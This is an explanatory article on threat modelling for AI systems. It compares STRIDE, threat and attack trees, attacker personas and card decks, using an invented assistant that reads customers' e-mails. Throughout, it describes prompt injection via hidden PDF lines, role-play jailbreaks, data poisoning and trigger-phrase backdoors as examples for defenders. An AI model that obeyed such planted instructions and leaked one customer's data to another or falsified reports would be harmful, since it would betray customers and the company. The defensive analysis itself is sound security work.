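# Threat modelling for AI systems: how attack and misuse routes are listed, and how well the methods work

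## What does it mean to list the ways an AI system could be attacked or misused?

Threat modelling is the practice of examining a system's design to list the ways someone could deliberately attack or misuse it, and deciding what to do about them. Security teams developed it for ordinary software and now also apply it to AI systems. The work usually starts from a diagram or a written description, so a team can do it before the system runs. In penetration testing, by contrast, hired attackers try to break into a working system and report which attacks worked.

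The main output of threat modelling is a list of threats. For an AI assistant that answers customers' e-mails, one entry might be that a sender hides instructions in an attachment and the assistant follows them, putting another customer's data into its reply.

A threat, in this sense, is a specific way someone could cause harm to a system or through it. A flaw, which security specialists usually call a vulnerability, is a weakness that makes the threat possible. An attack is an attempt to carry out the threat. In the e-mail case, the threat is the leak of one customer's data to another. The flaw is that the assistant can read every customer's file while it answers one of them, and the attack is the message someone sends to cause the leak. Some official usage is broader. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a threat is any circumstance or event that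 could do harm through an information system, so a flood or a careless deletion would count. The narrower sense excludes accidents, which it leaves to safety engineering.

Misuse is harmful use of a system that works as built, often by an authorised user, such as an employee who has the firm's assistant write convincing fraud letters to its customers. An attack can also have misuse as its purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by NIST, has a category for attackers who defeat an owner's restrictions on a model in order to put it to harmful use. If the owner has set no restrictions, the same misuse requires no attack. Much of the security literature does not extend to misuse. For example, *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 198 works on attacks and defences but left the consequences of misuse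 out of scope. A team that drew its list only from such work would have little on misuse.

### The four questions

Practitioners often organise the work around four questions. The wording below comes from *What is threat modeling?* in the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by fifteen specialists.

- "What are we working on?" The team describes the system, often with a data flow diagram, which is a drawing of outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows of data between them.
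- "What can go wrong?" The team lists threats.
- "What are we going to do about it?" For each threat, the team can reduce the risk, remove it by redesign, pass it to someone else or accept it.
- "Did we do a good enough job?" The team checks its own work.

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, describes repeatedly revising the wording of the questions between 2006 and 2014. He prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" suggests that a team must analyse everything that already exists, not just the part it is changing. He keeps "What can go wrong?" loose so that people without security training can answer it and meetings do not turn into arguments about what counts as a threat.

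Shostack's own version of the last question lacks the word "enough". It began as a mechanical check of whether a diagram existed, whether the team had found some threats, and whether anyone had filed them as bugs. Later it came to cover whether the work was effective and efficient. The Manifesto group, which included Shostack, added "enough" with beginners in mind. He sees the benefit, but objects that it is hard to judge what counts as "good enough" and that the phrase distracts from long-term results, such as whether penetration tests and incident reports turn up fewer problems over the years.

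None of the mechanical checks can reveal an omission, because a diagram, a list and a stack of bug reports can all exist while the list lacks an important threat. Incident reports do expose omissions, but only after the harm. Researchers who compare methods therefore need a stricter standard. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set a demanding one when it designed its own method with four aims: no false positives, no overlooked threats, the same result whoever does the work, and a reasonable cost. *Threat Modeling*, the institute's survey of twelve methods (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018), describes these aims but mentions only one trial of the method, on a single scenario.

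Threat modelling methods differ mainly in how teams use them to answer the question "What can go wrong?" People outside the team who test these methods are trying to answer the question "Did we do a good enough job?"

### An assistant that reads customers' e-mail

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, studied a real company's assistant, which reads customers' e-mails and PDF attachments, looks up records and writes customised market reports. The system's data flow diagram has 46 elements: 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. A process is a step that acts on data, such as extracting text from a PDF. A data store is where data is kept, such as a table of customer profiles.

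Only some of the processes use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in response to instructions. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues count three language-model components, although their threat analysis covers four processes: reading PDFs, processing validated e-mails, preparing customer records and writing reports. The company uses Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rather than developing its own models.

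So most of the diagram is ordinary software, and ordinary threats still apply to it. Moia and colleagues define a language-model system as a set of components that may include a user interface, databases and connections to other programs as well as the model, and they argue that a security assessment has to cover the weaknesses of each. In one of their examples, a fault in an open-source dependency of ChatGPT exposed users' names, e-mail addresses and payment details without anyone having to trick the model.

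The model adds new places to attack, and Vassilev and colleagues describe them in the order they arise during the system's life, starting with the training data. Developers collect text from across the web, and some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Training turns the data into weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Someone who can change the weights can change that behaviour, including by removing the model's refusals.

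Once the model is in service, attackers can target its input. The developer usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text, and an attacker may try to override or read them. Many systems also fetch documents while they work and add them to the input. In the e-mail assistant, anyone who knows the company's address can supply such a document by sending an e-mail.

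Outputs can also cause harm, because a company may display them on a web page or run them as commands before anyone has checked them. The risk is greater when the model has tools, which are functions it can call to search a database or send a message. A model that uses tools over several steps is called an agent. It takes the results of one step as input to the next, so a single malicious document can influence a whole series of actions. Outside suppliers can introduce weaknesses anywhere in the system, since a company may get its model, datasets, plug-ins and software libraries from different firms and can inspect few of them closely.

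### The main families of attack

The definitions in this table largely follow the glossary of Vassilev and colleagues; the cases are invented.

| Family | What the attacker does | A case in the e-mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a finished model misjudges it | A sender rewords a repeat request until the check for duplicates lets it through |
| Data poisoning | Alters training or reference data to change what a model does | A customer plants false figures in records that later reports draw on |
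| Backdoor | Poisons a model so that a chosen trigger sets off behaviour the attacker wants | The supplier's model praises one company whenever a certain phrase appears |
| Model extraction | Works out a model's structure or weights, usually by sending it many queries | A competitor requests thousands of reports and builds a close copy of the model |
| Inference about training data | Finds out whether a record was in the training data, or recovers facts about those data | If the company has trained the model further on customer files, an outsider tests whether a rival's file was among them |
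| Prompt injection | Places text in a language model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions | A PDF contains a hidden line telling the assistant to include other customers' figures |
| Jailbreak | Words a request so that the model produces output its restrictions forbid | A user invents a role-play to get a fraudulent letter that the model would otherwise refuse to write |

Some of these attacks have happened outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues describe how, around 2016, attackers tried to poison Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of e-mails so that it would learn to let their later messages through. One type of attack can also help with another. Model extraction is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker who knows a model's weights can design much stronger evasion attacks.

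Prompt injection can be direct, where the user types the hostile text, or indirect, where a third party puts it somewhere the system will read it. In the indirect form, the user is often the victim. Both work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The hidden line in the PDF reaches the model as text, just as the developer's instructions do.

The families overlap more than they appear to in a table. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "data poisoning" for interference with training data, while Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also apply it to malicious data fed into a working system. A customer record with a planted instruction is therefore indirect prompt injection under the NIST glossary and could be data poisoning under the broader usage. Two teams can list the same threat under different names, and whoever scores their lists must decide whether the entries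 match.

The catalogue is also incomplete. Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that nobody caused deliberately and conventional attacks on the computers that run a model. They present their terms as a starting point in a field that produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

### Scoring a threat list

Suppose that 60 threats apply to the e-mail assistant. A team lists 25, and 20 of those are valid. The other 5 are false positives, threats on the list that do not apply to the system. The 40 that the team failed to list are false negatives. Two fractions describe the result:

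- Precision is the share of listed threats that are valid: 20 / 25 = 0.80.
- Recall is the share of applicable threats that the team found: 20 / 60 = 0.33.

Anyone checking this list would find it reliable, since four in five entries are valid. But it omits two thirds of what could go wrong, and a reader can't tell that from the list itself. A second team might list 90 threats, 45 of them valid, for a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.75. Which list is better depends on whether it is worse for the second team's colleagues to work through 45 invalid entries or for the first team's company to run 40 risks it has never considered.

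The number 60 is the weak point in this arithmetic, because no real system comes with a complete list of its threats. Researchers instead use a reference list, which may come from a panel of experts, a published catalogue or a record of known flaws. Suppose the experts' list for the assistant has only 40 of the 60 threats, including 16 of the first team's 20 valid entries. Measured precision falls to 16 / 25, or 0.64, and measured recall rises to 16 / 40, or 0.40, even though the team's list has not changed. The team's other four valid threats now count as false positives because the experts had not thought of them.

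A scorer can avoid this by judging each unmatched entry on its merits, but that is not always easy. For the entry "an attacker poisons the model's training data", one scorer might strike it out because the company trains nothing, while another might keep it because the supplier trains the model and the company would suffer the effects. Scores also depend on how teams divide their entries. If one team writes a single entry for hostile text in incoming messages and another writes separate entries for e-mails and PDFs, their scores differ even though they have noticed the same thing.

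For AI systems, the usual substitute is a published catalogue. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three methods against the top ten risks for language-model applications compiled by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. They recorded which of the ten categories each method's threats fell into, counting only clear matches. This gives a rough idea of recall but not of precision, because threats outside the ten categories are left out of the comparison whether or not they are valid. The measure is also coarse, since one prompt-injection threat is enough for that category to count as covered, even if the team has missed three other routes for the same attack.

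The catalogue also changes between editions. OWASP (2026) issued a new one in August, which it describes as the work of hundreds of experts drawing on thousands of real incidents. Nine of the ten categories carry over from the edition that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used. The tenth, "system prompt leakage", is gone, and the summary in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists "hidden context exposure" instead. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires, rose from sixth place to third.

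Practitioners' votes kept prompt injection first in OWASP's top ten. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it would not have made the list on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop this attack, so fewer successful cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the same gap would appear if practitioners overrated the danger, and the counts alone don't show which explanation is right. A team that lists prompt injection would score a hit against the practitioners' ranking, but a strict scorer using a top ten built from incident counts would mark the same entry as a false positive.

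## How does a checklist turn a system diagram into a list of threats?

The best-known checklist for finding threats is STRIDE, named after the initials of six types of threat. The cases below are invented examples involving the e-mail assistant.

- Spoofing: pretending to be another person or program. A competitor writes to the assistant under a customer's name.
- Tampering: changing data or code without permission. Someone alters the figures in a stored customer profile.
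- Repudiation: denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. A customer claims never to have ordered a report.
- Information disclosure: giving data to someone with no right to see them. A report reaches the wrong company.
- Denial of service: making a system unavailable to the people who need it. A flood of attachments stops all reports.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining rights that the system should have refused. An outsider gets the assistant to run a search that only staff may run.

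STRIDE's threat types overlap. For example, someone who gains an administrator's rights can then tamper with data. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that the scheme is not a rigorous classification. This matters little to a team that only wants to find threats, because a threat that comes up under two types is still on the list.

Two Microsoft employees, Kohnfelder and Garg, devised the scheme. In *The threats to our products* (1999), they urged every product team at the company to use it during design. The paper appeared in an internal journal and, according to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, was not public for more than a decade. Kohnfelder and Garg worked through the threat types one by one without a diagram, giving examples of each and naming the kinds of product it could affect.

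Many early threat modelling sessions at Microsoft were brainstorms, and Shostack recalls in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that even experts could not be sure their results were complete or repeatable. Many engineers also did not know how to follow the advice to "think like an attacker". Microsoft therefore adopted a method centred on the diagram, called "STRIDE per element". A team goes through the data flow diagram piece by piece and considers only the threat types that tend to affect each kind of piece.

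### From the diagram to 166 pairs

The team first draws the diagram and adds trust boundaries, which are lines marking where data pass between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. In the e-mail assistant, one line separates the customers from the company's systems. Mistakes at this stage carry through to the end, because nobody will examine an element missing from the diagram.

*Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) suggests some simple checks for the diagram. Every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it, and data can only enter a store through a process. The paper's example is a system that collects sales figures from a firm's sales staff. The first diagram showed the figures going into a database that nobody read. The customer had never mentioned any readers, and a designer might have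 called them out of scope, but anyone who can read the database can also leak its contents.

Next, the team writes down its security assumptions, which determine which threats apply. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had teams of master's students analyse a digital newspaper system that was assumed to have no logins, logs or encryption. This ruled out threats involving weak encryption, because there was no encryption to break. Two teams added their own assumptions. One assumed that storage was unlimited, which removed some denial-of-service threats. The other assumed that the newspaper shared its storage with other systems, which added threats of information disclosure. If the e-mail assistant's team assumes that its model supplier is secure, it rules out most supply-chain threats without examining them.

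The team then matches elements to threat types. According to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, only some of the six types apply to each kind of element. The table shows the standard mapping and how many element-threat pairs it produces for the e-mail assistant.

| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E | Number in the assistant | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | X | | X | | | | 2 | 4 |
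| Process | X | X | X | X | X | X | 10 | 60 |
| Data store | | X | | X | X | | 7 | 21 |
| Data flow | | X | | X | X | | 27 | 81 |
| Pairs of each type | 12 | 44 | 12 | 44 | 44 | 10 | 46 | 166 |

So the team has 166 pairs to consider before it has written down any specific threats. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service make up 132 of them, or about 80%, because the diagram has many flows and stores. That share doesn't reflect how much each type would harm the company.

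The mapping also varies a little between versions. In *Threat Trees*, Shostack (2014) adds repudiation for data stores that hold logs and, as an experiment, spoofing for data flows. The spoofing addition alone would add 27 pairs to the assistant's total, although he expects most of those threats to duplicate others.

### Following the incoming PDF through the threat trees

To turn a pair such as "tampering, incoming PDF" into specific threats, the team uses a threat tree, which has a general threat at its root and more specific ways of carrying it out on its branches. Michael Howard and Steve Lipner's 2006 book *The Security Development Lifecycle* has 12 such trees, and Shostack's later set has 15.

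Hernan and colleagues used a tree to find a threat they had missed when discussing tampering with the sales figures. The first question in the tree for that pair was about replay, which means sending a genuine message again. A salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii could have submitted the same sales twice.

In the e-mail assistant, the incoming PDF is a data flow from the customer's e-mail to the process that reads attachments, so it has three pairs.

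Shostack's tree for tampering covers changes to the message, attacks on the channel it travels through, and manipulation of timing, such as replay. It also has a branch called "upstream insertion", where the attacker gets someone or something at one end of the flow to insert the data instead of altering the flow directly. A PDF with a hidden line of instructions fits this branch best, though not very well. The customer wrote the file and it arrives exactly as sent, so encryption and digital signatures don't help. Shostack's main remedy is to validate what comes in and what goes out, which works for a field that should contain a date but is much harder for a document in ordinary prose, where almost any sentence could be legitimate.

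For information disclosure, the tree starts with an eavesdropper who reads the attachment because the message or the channel has weak encryption or none. Even if the message is well encrypted, an eavesdropper may still see that a certain firm is writing to a market research company, which may interest the firm's rivals. Shostack also includes a branch for "effects", since people may reveal what they have read by acting on it.

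An attacker can deny service by corrupting messages, overloading the channel or disabling the process at the end of it. Disabling the process is a clear concern here. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues identified PDF reading as a target with all three methods they tried, because it runs compute-intensive model operations on files that outsiders supply.

None of these branches leads to the result the company might fear most, another customer's figures appearing in the reply. That disclosure happens on the outgoing report, several elements later in the diagram. The team will find the hidden instruction at one element and the leak at another, and the mapping table doesn't connect them. Shostack deliberately limits his trees to first-order threats, because adding everything an attacker could do next would make the trees unusable.

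Finally, the team documents each threat, for which STRIDE has no set format. The students in the newspaper study wrote "misuse cases", structured accounts of an attack that include the points where the system could prevent or detect it. Writing these took them, on average, as long as all the earlier steps together.

### Reduction

Opening every tree produces many threats. The students' diagrams were small, with 14.3 elements on average, yet Scandariato and colleagues counted an average of 214 applicable threats per diagram, or about 15 per element. At the same rate, the e-mail assistant would have nearly 700 threats.

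Teams shorten the list by treating similar elements of the same type as one, which is called reduction. For example, they note once that an eavesdropper can read unencrypted flows, instead of repeating it for each flow. In the newspaper study, this cut the target from 214 threats to about 60 different ones. If the assistant's team sorted its 27 flows into six groups, the 81 pairs for flows would become 18, and the total would fall from 166 to 103.

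In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues describe a more careful version, in which analysts copy a finding to every other place in the diagram where it holds, so their report at least names each location. If the team records the threat only once, a reader can't tell whether it checked the other flows or just assumed they were alike.

Merging elements is risky because elements that look alike may differ in a way that matters. Hernan and colleagues would merge elements only if they use the same technology and lie inside the same trust boundary. This rule separates the incoming PDF from the company's own stored records, but it doesn't separate the process that prepares customer records from the process that writes reports. Both processes use a language model and sit inside the company's systems, so a team could reasonably merge them. But only the process that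 writes reports sends its output to customers. If the team examines only the other process, it may conclude that a manipulated model could at worst spoil an internal file, and then apply that conclusion to the process that can send one customer's data to another.

A team can also save work by narrowing the scope. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues examined only the AI-assisted processes and the flows in and out of them, which made sense for a study of threats specific to generative AI. But a company that did the same before launch would not consider, for example, whether an outsider could register as a customer under a false name.

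### Working by interaction or by risk

In STRIDE per interaction, a variant that Shevchenko and colleagues list, the team considers a sender, a flow and a receiver together, so the incoming PDF becomes "a customer sends an attachment to the PDF reader". The team then considers two threats that the standard mapping leaves out for flows. These are spoofing, where the sender is not really the customer, and elevation of privilege, where the attachment makes the process do something the sender has no right to do. The per-element version also covers both, but it lists spoofing under the customer and elevation of privilege under the process. Microsoft's training page *Tampering* lists both the elements and the interactions at risk, so a team can work either way.

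Analysts can also combine the two. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), researchers went through the whole diagram of a healthcare assistant built on a language model, element by element. They then assigned the threats to eight security boundaries and treated every flow across a boundary as a possible attack route. This focuses attention on the places where outsiders can get in. But each interaction is still a single step, and the route from the hidden instruction to the leaked record has several steps.

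Another variant, eSTRIDE (for "extended STRIDE"), has the team set priorities before it looks for threats. In ordinary STRIDE, a team ranks threats by risk only after finding them, so it may spend hours on threats it later sets aside. With eSTRIDE, the team starts by listing the system's valuable assets and rating how much each one needs confidentiality, integrity and availability. It then follows the important assets through the diagram from source to destination and considers only the threat types that could affect a highly rated need.

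Tuma and colleagues illustrate this with a system that updates the software in a truck's control units. The team gives the software's integrity a high priority and its confidentiality and availability a low one, so it can skip information disclosure and denial of service. Spoofing and elevation of privilege are harder to skip because they can threaten any of the three properties.

The method assumes that the serious threats lie along the paths of the important assets. Tuma and colleagues say they did not investigate this assumption, though they found nothing in their two case studies that contradicted it.

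The method could fail for the e-mail assistant. Suppose the team gives a high rating only to the confidentiality of customer records. The records travel from the database through two processes to the finished report, so the team follows that path and leaves out tampering. But the trees' closest match to the hostile PDF is under tampering, and the PDF arrives by a flow that the stored records never use. The team might still find the threat by considering elevation of privilege at the report writer, but it would be less likely to notice where the attack begins.

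### Attack trees

An attack tree can connect steps that a checklist lists separately. In *Attack Trees*, Shostack (2014) quotes the security specialist Bruce Schneier, who in 1999 described a tree with the attacker's goal as its root and the ways of reaching that goal as its leaves. STRIDE's threat trees work the same way, but their roots come from the mapping table, whereas a team drawing its own tree can start from any outcome that worries it.

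An attacker needs only one of the options at an OR branch, but all of them at an AND branch. In the tree below, customer A wants one of customer B's records.

Goal: A obtains B's record (OR: any one of 1, 2 and 3)

1. The assistant puts B's record into A's report (AND: all of a, b and c)
   - a. A gets an instruction into the model's input (OR: in a PDF, in the text of an e-mail, or in A's own customer profile)
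   - b. The report writer is able to read B's record
   - c. No check stops the report before it goes out
2. A receives a report meant for B (OR: either one)
   - a. A takes over B's e-mail account
   - b. A changes the delivery address in B's profile
3. A reads the record where the company stores it (OR: either one)
   - a. A steals an employee's password
   - b. A opens B's dashboard because the system fails to check who is asking

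The tree contains seven routes to the goal, three through the first branch and two through each of the others. The company can close the first branch by preventing just one of its three conditions. If it limits the report writer to the records of the customer who placed the order, the three ways of planting an instruction no longer lead to B's record, and neither do any others that the team has not thought of. Filtering PDFs, by contrast, closes only one of the seven routes.

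Some software lets a team assign a cost to each step and see which attacks an attacker with a given budget could afford. Costs add up at an AND branch, while at an OR branch the attacker can take the cheapest option.

Shostack recommends building trees mainly from OR branches, with an attacker's goal or a high-impact action at the root. He warns that outlines often leave it unclear whether their lines are joined by "and" or "or", which changes the meaning. When a safeguard already prevents a step, he advises marking the step instead of deleting it, so others can see the team considered it. To look for gaps, the team can revisit each node and ask whether the same thing could happen another way, perhaps using STRIDE as a prompt.

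That last check depends heavily on who performs it. Shevchenko and colleagues note that attack trees assume considerable security expertise and offer no guidance on assessing sub-goals or attacks. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection could draw a neat tree for the leaked record with only the second and third branches.

### The limits of a completed checklist

A team that has worked through all 166 pairs can show that it considered every one. If a team skips a pair, such as "tampering, customer profiles", a reviewer can see the empty box. Brainstorming doesn't show what was skipped, and Hernan and colleagues point out that its result depends on what people know and happen to remember at the time.

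Whether the boxes cover the threats depends on where the boxes came from. The mapping comes from Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard's unpublished analysis of known software flaws. Shostack says that it concentrates on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates, and he doesn't claim that it applies everywhere. For example, he says another organisation might want to fill the blank box for information disclosure by an outside party, which would describe some privacy problems well. In the assistant's case, that could be a customer who passes on a confidential report.

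The trees have the same limitation. Each of Shostack's trees ends in a branch labelled "other", which he says makes it technically complete, but he advises most teams not to spend much time on that branch. Hernan and colleagues also admit that they cannot prove that dealing with every threat to every component makes the whole system safe, because threats often appear only when someone joins separate systems together.

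Some harms fit none of the six types. The textbook chapter *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (University of Wisconsin-Madison, 2025) gives the example of a medical device that injures a patient after a configuration error. It suggests adding a second D to the acronym, for "damage" or "danger". A co-author of the textbook put together the original acronym.

Kohnfelder and Garg had also listed threats "beyond the basic threats", including administrators who abuse their powers and trusted products that send users' data back to the vendor. They thought software could not fully deal with these and customers would also need policies and procedures. An employee who has the e-mail assistant write fraudulent letters presents a similar problem. The employee logs in under their own name, uses only the access they were given, alters no stored data and may leave a complete record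 of what they did.

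## How do invented attackers and card decks produce threats?

A team can also start from possible attackers instead of the system diagram. The employee who has the e-mail assistant write fraudulent letters is hard to fit into a STRIDE table but easy to describe as a person with debts, a valid login and a good idea of which customers pay invoices without checking them. Some teams invent attackers like this and work out what each would do. Others use a deck of cards to prompt ideas about who might attack, why and how.

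### Persona non grata

Product designers often write personas, which are descriptions of imaginary users, normally based on interviews and surveys of real ones. A persona non grata, Latin for "unwelcome person", describes an imaginary attacker. Mead (2017) traces the method to DePaul University in the Software Engineering Institute course *Advanced Threat Modeling (ATM)*. Teams tend to brainstorm these personas rather than research them, so an invented attacker may not resemble anyone real.

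The team answers four questions about each attacker:

1. Motivation: does the attacker want money, revenge, recognition or just a laugh?
2. Goals: what outcome would satisfy that motive, and how does the attacker hope to avoid being caught?
3. Skills: which abilities, equipment, access or contacts could the attacker draw on?
4. Misuse cases: what steps could the attacker take to reach those goals?

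Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, illustrates this with "Mike", a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a local authority. After leaving the contractor, he applied for a job with the authority, which turned him down, and he wants to get even with both. His goals are to make raw sewage leak into parks and rivers, pass the leaks off as malfunctions and start a public backlash. He knows the control computers, their programs and the radio protocols, and he can get hold of specialised equipment. Mead gives him four misuse cases:

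- He steals a control computer and radio equipment from his former employer.
- He uses the computer to set up a fake pumping station that can send radio signals.
- He gets into the control system remotely and disables the alarms at the pumping stations.
- He orders the stations by radio to release sewage.

Mike is based on Vitek Boden, whom a court convicted of causing a sewage release in Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, in 2000.

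A team using STRIDE might have listed a fake station under spoofing and the disabled alarms under tampering, at different elements of the diagram. Imagining Mike as the attacker connects them as steps in one plan. The theft happens at another company, so it might not have appeared on the authority's diagram. Mead already knew how the real attack went, so the example illustrates what the method produces but isn't evidence of whether a team would have foreseen the attack.

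Mead's misuse cases are one line each. A fuller misuse case is written like a "use case", which is a step-by-step account of how someone gets a task done with a system, except that the person is an attacker. The students in the newspaper study used this fuller format, which makes the team check whether each step is possible.

### Two attackers for the e-mail assistant

The first invented attacker is a customer who wants a false report. She owns a small firm, needs a bank loan and would like a respected research company to state that her market is growing. She can't program, but she has a genuine account and knows from earlier orders how the assistant uses her attachments. Her misuse cases could include:

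- She attaches a PDF with invented sales figures, and the assistant treats them as facts.
- She hides a line in the PDF telling the assistant to report 30% growth (prompt injection).
- She sends small false updates over several months, so that her stored record supports the claim (data poisoning, in the broader sense).
- She rewords the same order to get past the check for duplicates, until one of the reports suits her (evasion).

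A full misuse case for the hidden line has to explain how the line reaches the process that writes reports. In Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' diagram, that process receives authorisation data and prepared records, not the e-mails themselves. The line must therefore get into the customer's record and still be there after the record is prepared. The company could remove invisible text when it reads the PDF, mark customers' own claims as unverified in the record, or have someone check the growth figure against its source before the report goes out.

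The second attacker is a former contractor who labelled training data. This persona needs an extra assumption, because the real company trains no models. Suppose that it has also built a small model to sort incoming e-mails into orders, duplicates and junk, and that it paid the contractor to label several thousand old messages as examples. It then ended his contract early, and he wants revenge. He knows the labelling rules and which messages are hard to classify. His misuse cases could include:

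- Before leaving, he labelled one customer's orders as junk, so the model learned to discard them (data poisoning).
- He labelled every message containing an odd phrase as an order, and now uses the phrase to get junk accepted (a backdoor).
- He logs in to a labelling account that nobody closed and changes labels before the next round of training.
- He writes messages that exploit the hard cases he remembers, without having altered anything (evasion).
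- He kept copies of customers' e-mails and sells them.

The labelling tool and the training examples aren't among the diagram's 46 elements, so a team would miss them by checking each element but find them by asking what this man had access to. The persona also prompts the team to ask whether the model has already been trained on the bad labels by the time they meet.

Many threats fit neither persona. The customer cares about her own market and has no reason to look for another firm's records, so the team could miss the leak at the root of the attack tree in the previous section. Neither persona leads naturally to a competitor who copies the model's behaviour, an employee who writes fraud letters or a compromised supplier. The team could add a persona for each, but only if it already suspected that such a person mattered.

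Slight evidence from the real project suggests that naming attackers helps. Seven of the company's developers rated three AI-specific methods, and all three scored lowest on threats that involve people as well as technology. The two methods that explicitly consider possible attackers scored slightly higher on these threats than the third, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that considering attackers may be the reason. However, the developers had only read a report on the methods, not used them.

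### The Security Cards

The Security Cards give a team prompts before it has any particular attacker in mind. Denning, Friedman and Kohno (2013), in *The Security Cards*, describe a deck of 42 cards in four groups, which they call dimensions. Three concern the attacker, and the fourth concerns the people whom an attack might harm. Their information sheet lists 38 topics:

| Dimension | Question for the team | Topics | Examples |
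|---|---|---|---|
| Human impact | What could people lose? | 8 | Personal data, relationships, emotional wellbeing |
| Adversary's motivations | Who might attack, and why? | 12 | Money, politics, curiosity or boredom |
| Adversary's resources | What does the attacker have? | 10 | Inside knowledge, time, impunity |
| Adversary's methods | How might the attack work? | 8 | Indirect attack, manipulation or coercion, attack cover-up |

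Each card has a title and a photograph on the front, with questions and examples on the back. The "Expertise" card in the University of Washington's *Adversary's Resources* (2013) prompts players to consider how different skills would widen the range of possible attacks. Its examples are a novice at breaking into networks, an expert lock-picker and a proficient con artist. An attacker may therefore be someone who can't write code but could talk an employee into changing a delivery address.

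The University of Washington's *Multi-Dimensions of Threat Discovery* describes a classroom session for groups of three or four. After reading at least one card from each dimension, a group spends five minutes identifying the people who use the system or are affected by it, and seven minutes on how it could harm them. The group then has 10 to 15 minutes to combine cards from at least two dimensions, chosen at random or on purpose, and think of threats that fit. Finally, it picks the three most relevant threats and explains its choice to the class.

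For the e-mail assistant, a group might combine the cards "Financial Wellbeing", "Inside Knowledge" and "Manipulation or Coercion", and could well think of the employee with the fraud letters. With the "Relationships" card, they might think of a customer who leaves after receiving an insulting report that someone else engineered.

The 38 topics allow 536 pairs of cards from different dimensions, and a group can discuss only a few of them in 15 minutes. Unlike a team with a STRIDE table, the group has no record of which pairs it skipped. The teaching notes let each group decide whether "relevant" means how realistic an attempt is, how likely it is to succeed or how much damage it would do. This suits a class that is learning to think about security, but a company would need to agree on one meaning before comparing two groups' lists.

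### The SEI's hybrid method

In the SEI's own comparison, teams with the cards found the most types of threat but varied a great deal, while teams with personas found fewer types but agreed more. The institute combined the two in the hope of getting both benefits. Mead describes five steps:

1. The team agrees on definitions, the system's business goal, its assets and its security goals, and gathers whatever documents exist.
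2. Users or buyers, developers and security experts brainstorm with the cards. They record what an attack could harm, who might attack and how, without rejecting ideas that seem unlikely. For each way of attacking, they check whether they have a persona capable of it.
3. The team removes personas that are unlikely or have no realistic way to attack, and writes misuse cases for the rest.
4. It records each threat in a form with seven fields.
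5. It continues with a formal risk assessment.

The customer's hidden instruction would produce an entry like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | A customer who needs a favourable report |
| Purpose | To persuade a bank to lend her money |
| Target | The accuracy of the customer's report |
| Action | Hides an instruction in a PDF attached to an order |
| Result | The company sends out a report with a false growth figure |
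| Impact | High |
| Threat type | Tampering |

The form makes duplicates and missing details easier to spot. Analysts may still disagree about some entries, and another might reasonably enter "elevation of privilege" as the threat type.

Step 3 is the riskiest for an AI system, because a team can judge whether an attack is realistic only if it knows what attacks are possible. Developers who have never heard of prompt injection might remove the customer because she can't program, and the final list wouldn't show that anyone had considered her. Mead proposed checking for this by counting the ideas that teams drop at step 3 and comparing them with a reference list of real threats.

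*Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* (Mead, 2021) reports that a team had since tried the method on a medium-sized real project. The team adapted it to the interests of the project's managers, and Mead could draw no general conclusions from the trial. Applying the method to systems that use machine learning was still an idea for future research.

### Card decks for machine learning

The Security Cards contain little that is specific to AI because they fit almost any technology. Newer decks include knowledge about AI, so players don't need to have heard of an attack if a card describes it. That makes these decks closer to a checklist that a group talks through.

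PLOT4ai is a library of AI threats in card form that dates from about seven months before the launch of ChatGPT. An earlier version had 86 threats, and the new release has more than 138, according to its creator's talk on *PLOT4AI 2.0*. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists eight categories in the deck, and only one is cybersecurity. Others include bias, transparency and environmental impact, where harm often occurs without an attacker. A team that wants a list of deliberate attacks would have to sort through the deck, although the wider range may help it notice misuse.

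*Elevation of MLsec* (Sørensen, 2024) focuses more narrowly on security and adapts Elevation of Privilege, Shostack's card game based on STRIDE. The deck has 48 risk cards and four wildcards for players' own ideas, in four suits: dataset, input, model and output. Most of the risks come from a framework by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group, with some additions for language models. Players can mix the two games' decks, which would suit the e-mail assistant because most of it is ordinary software. The cards list risks but not remedies.

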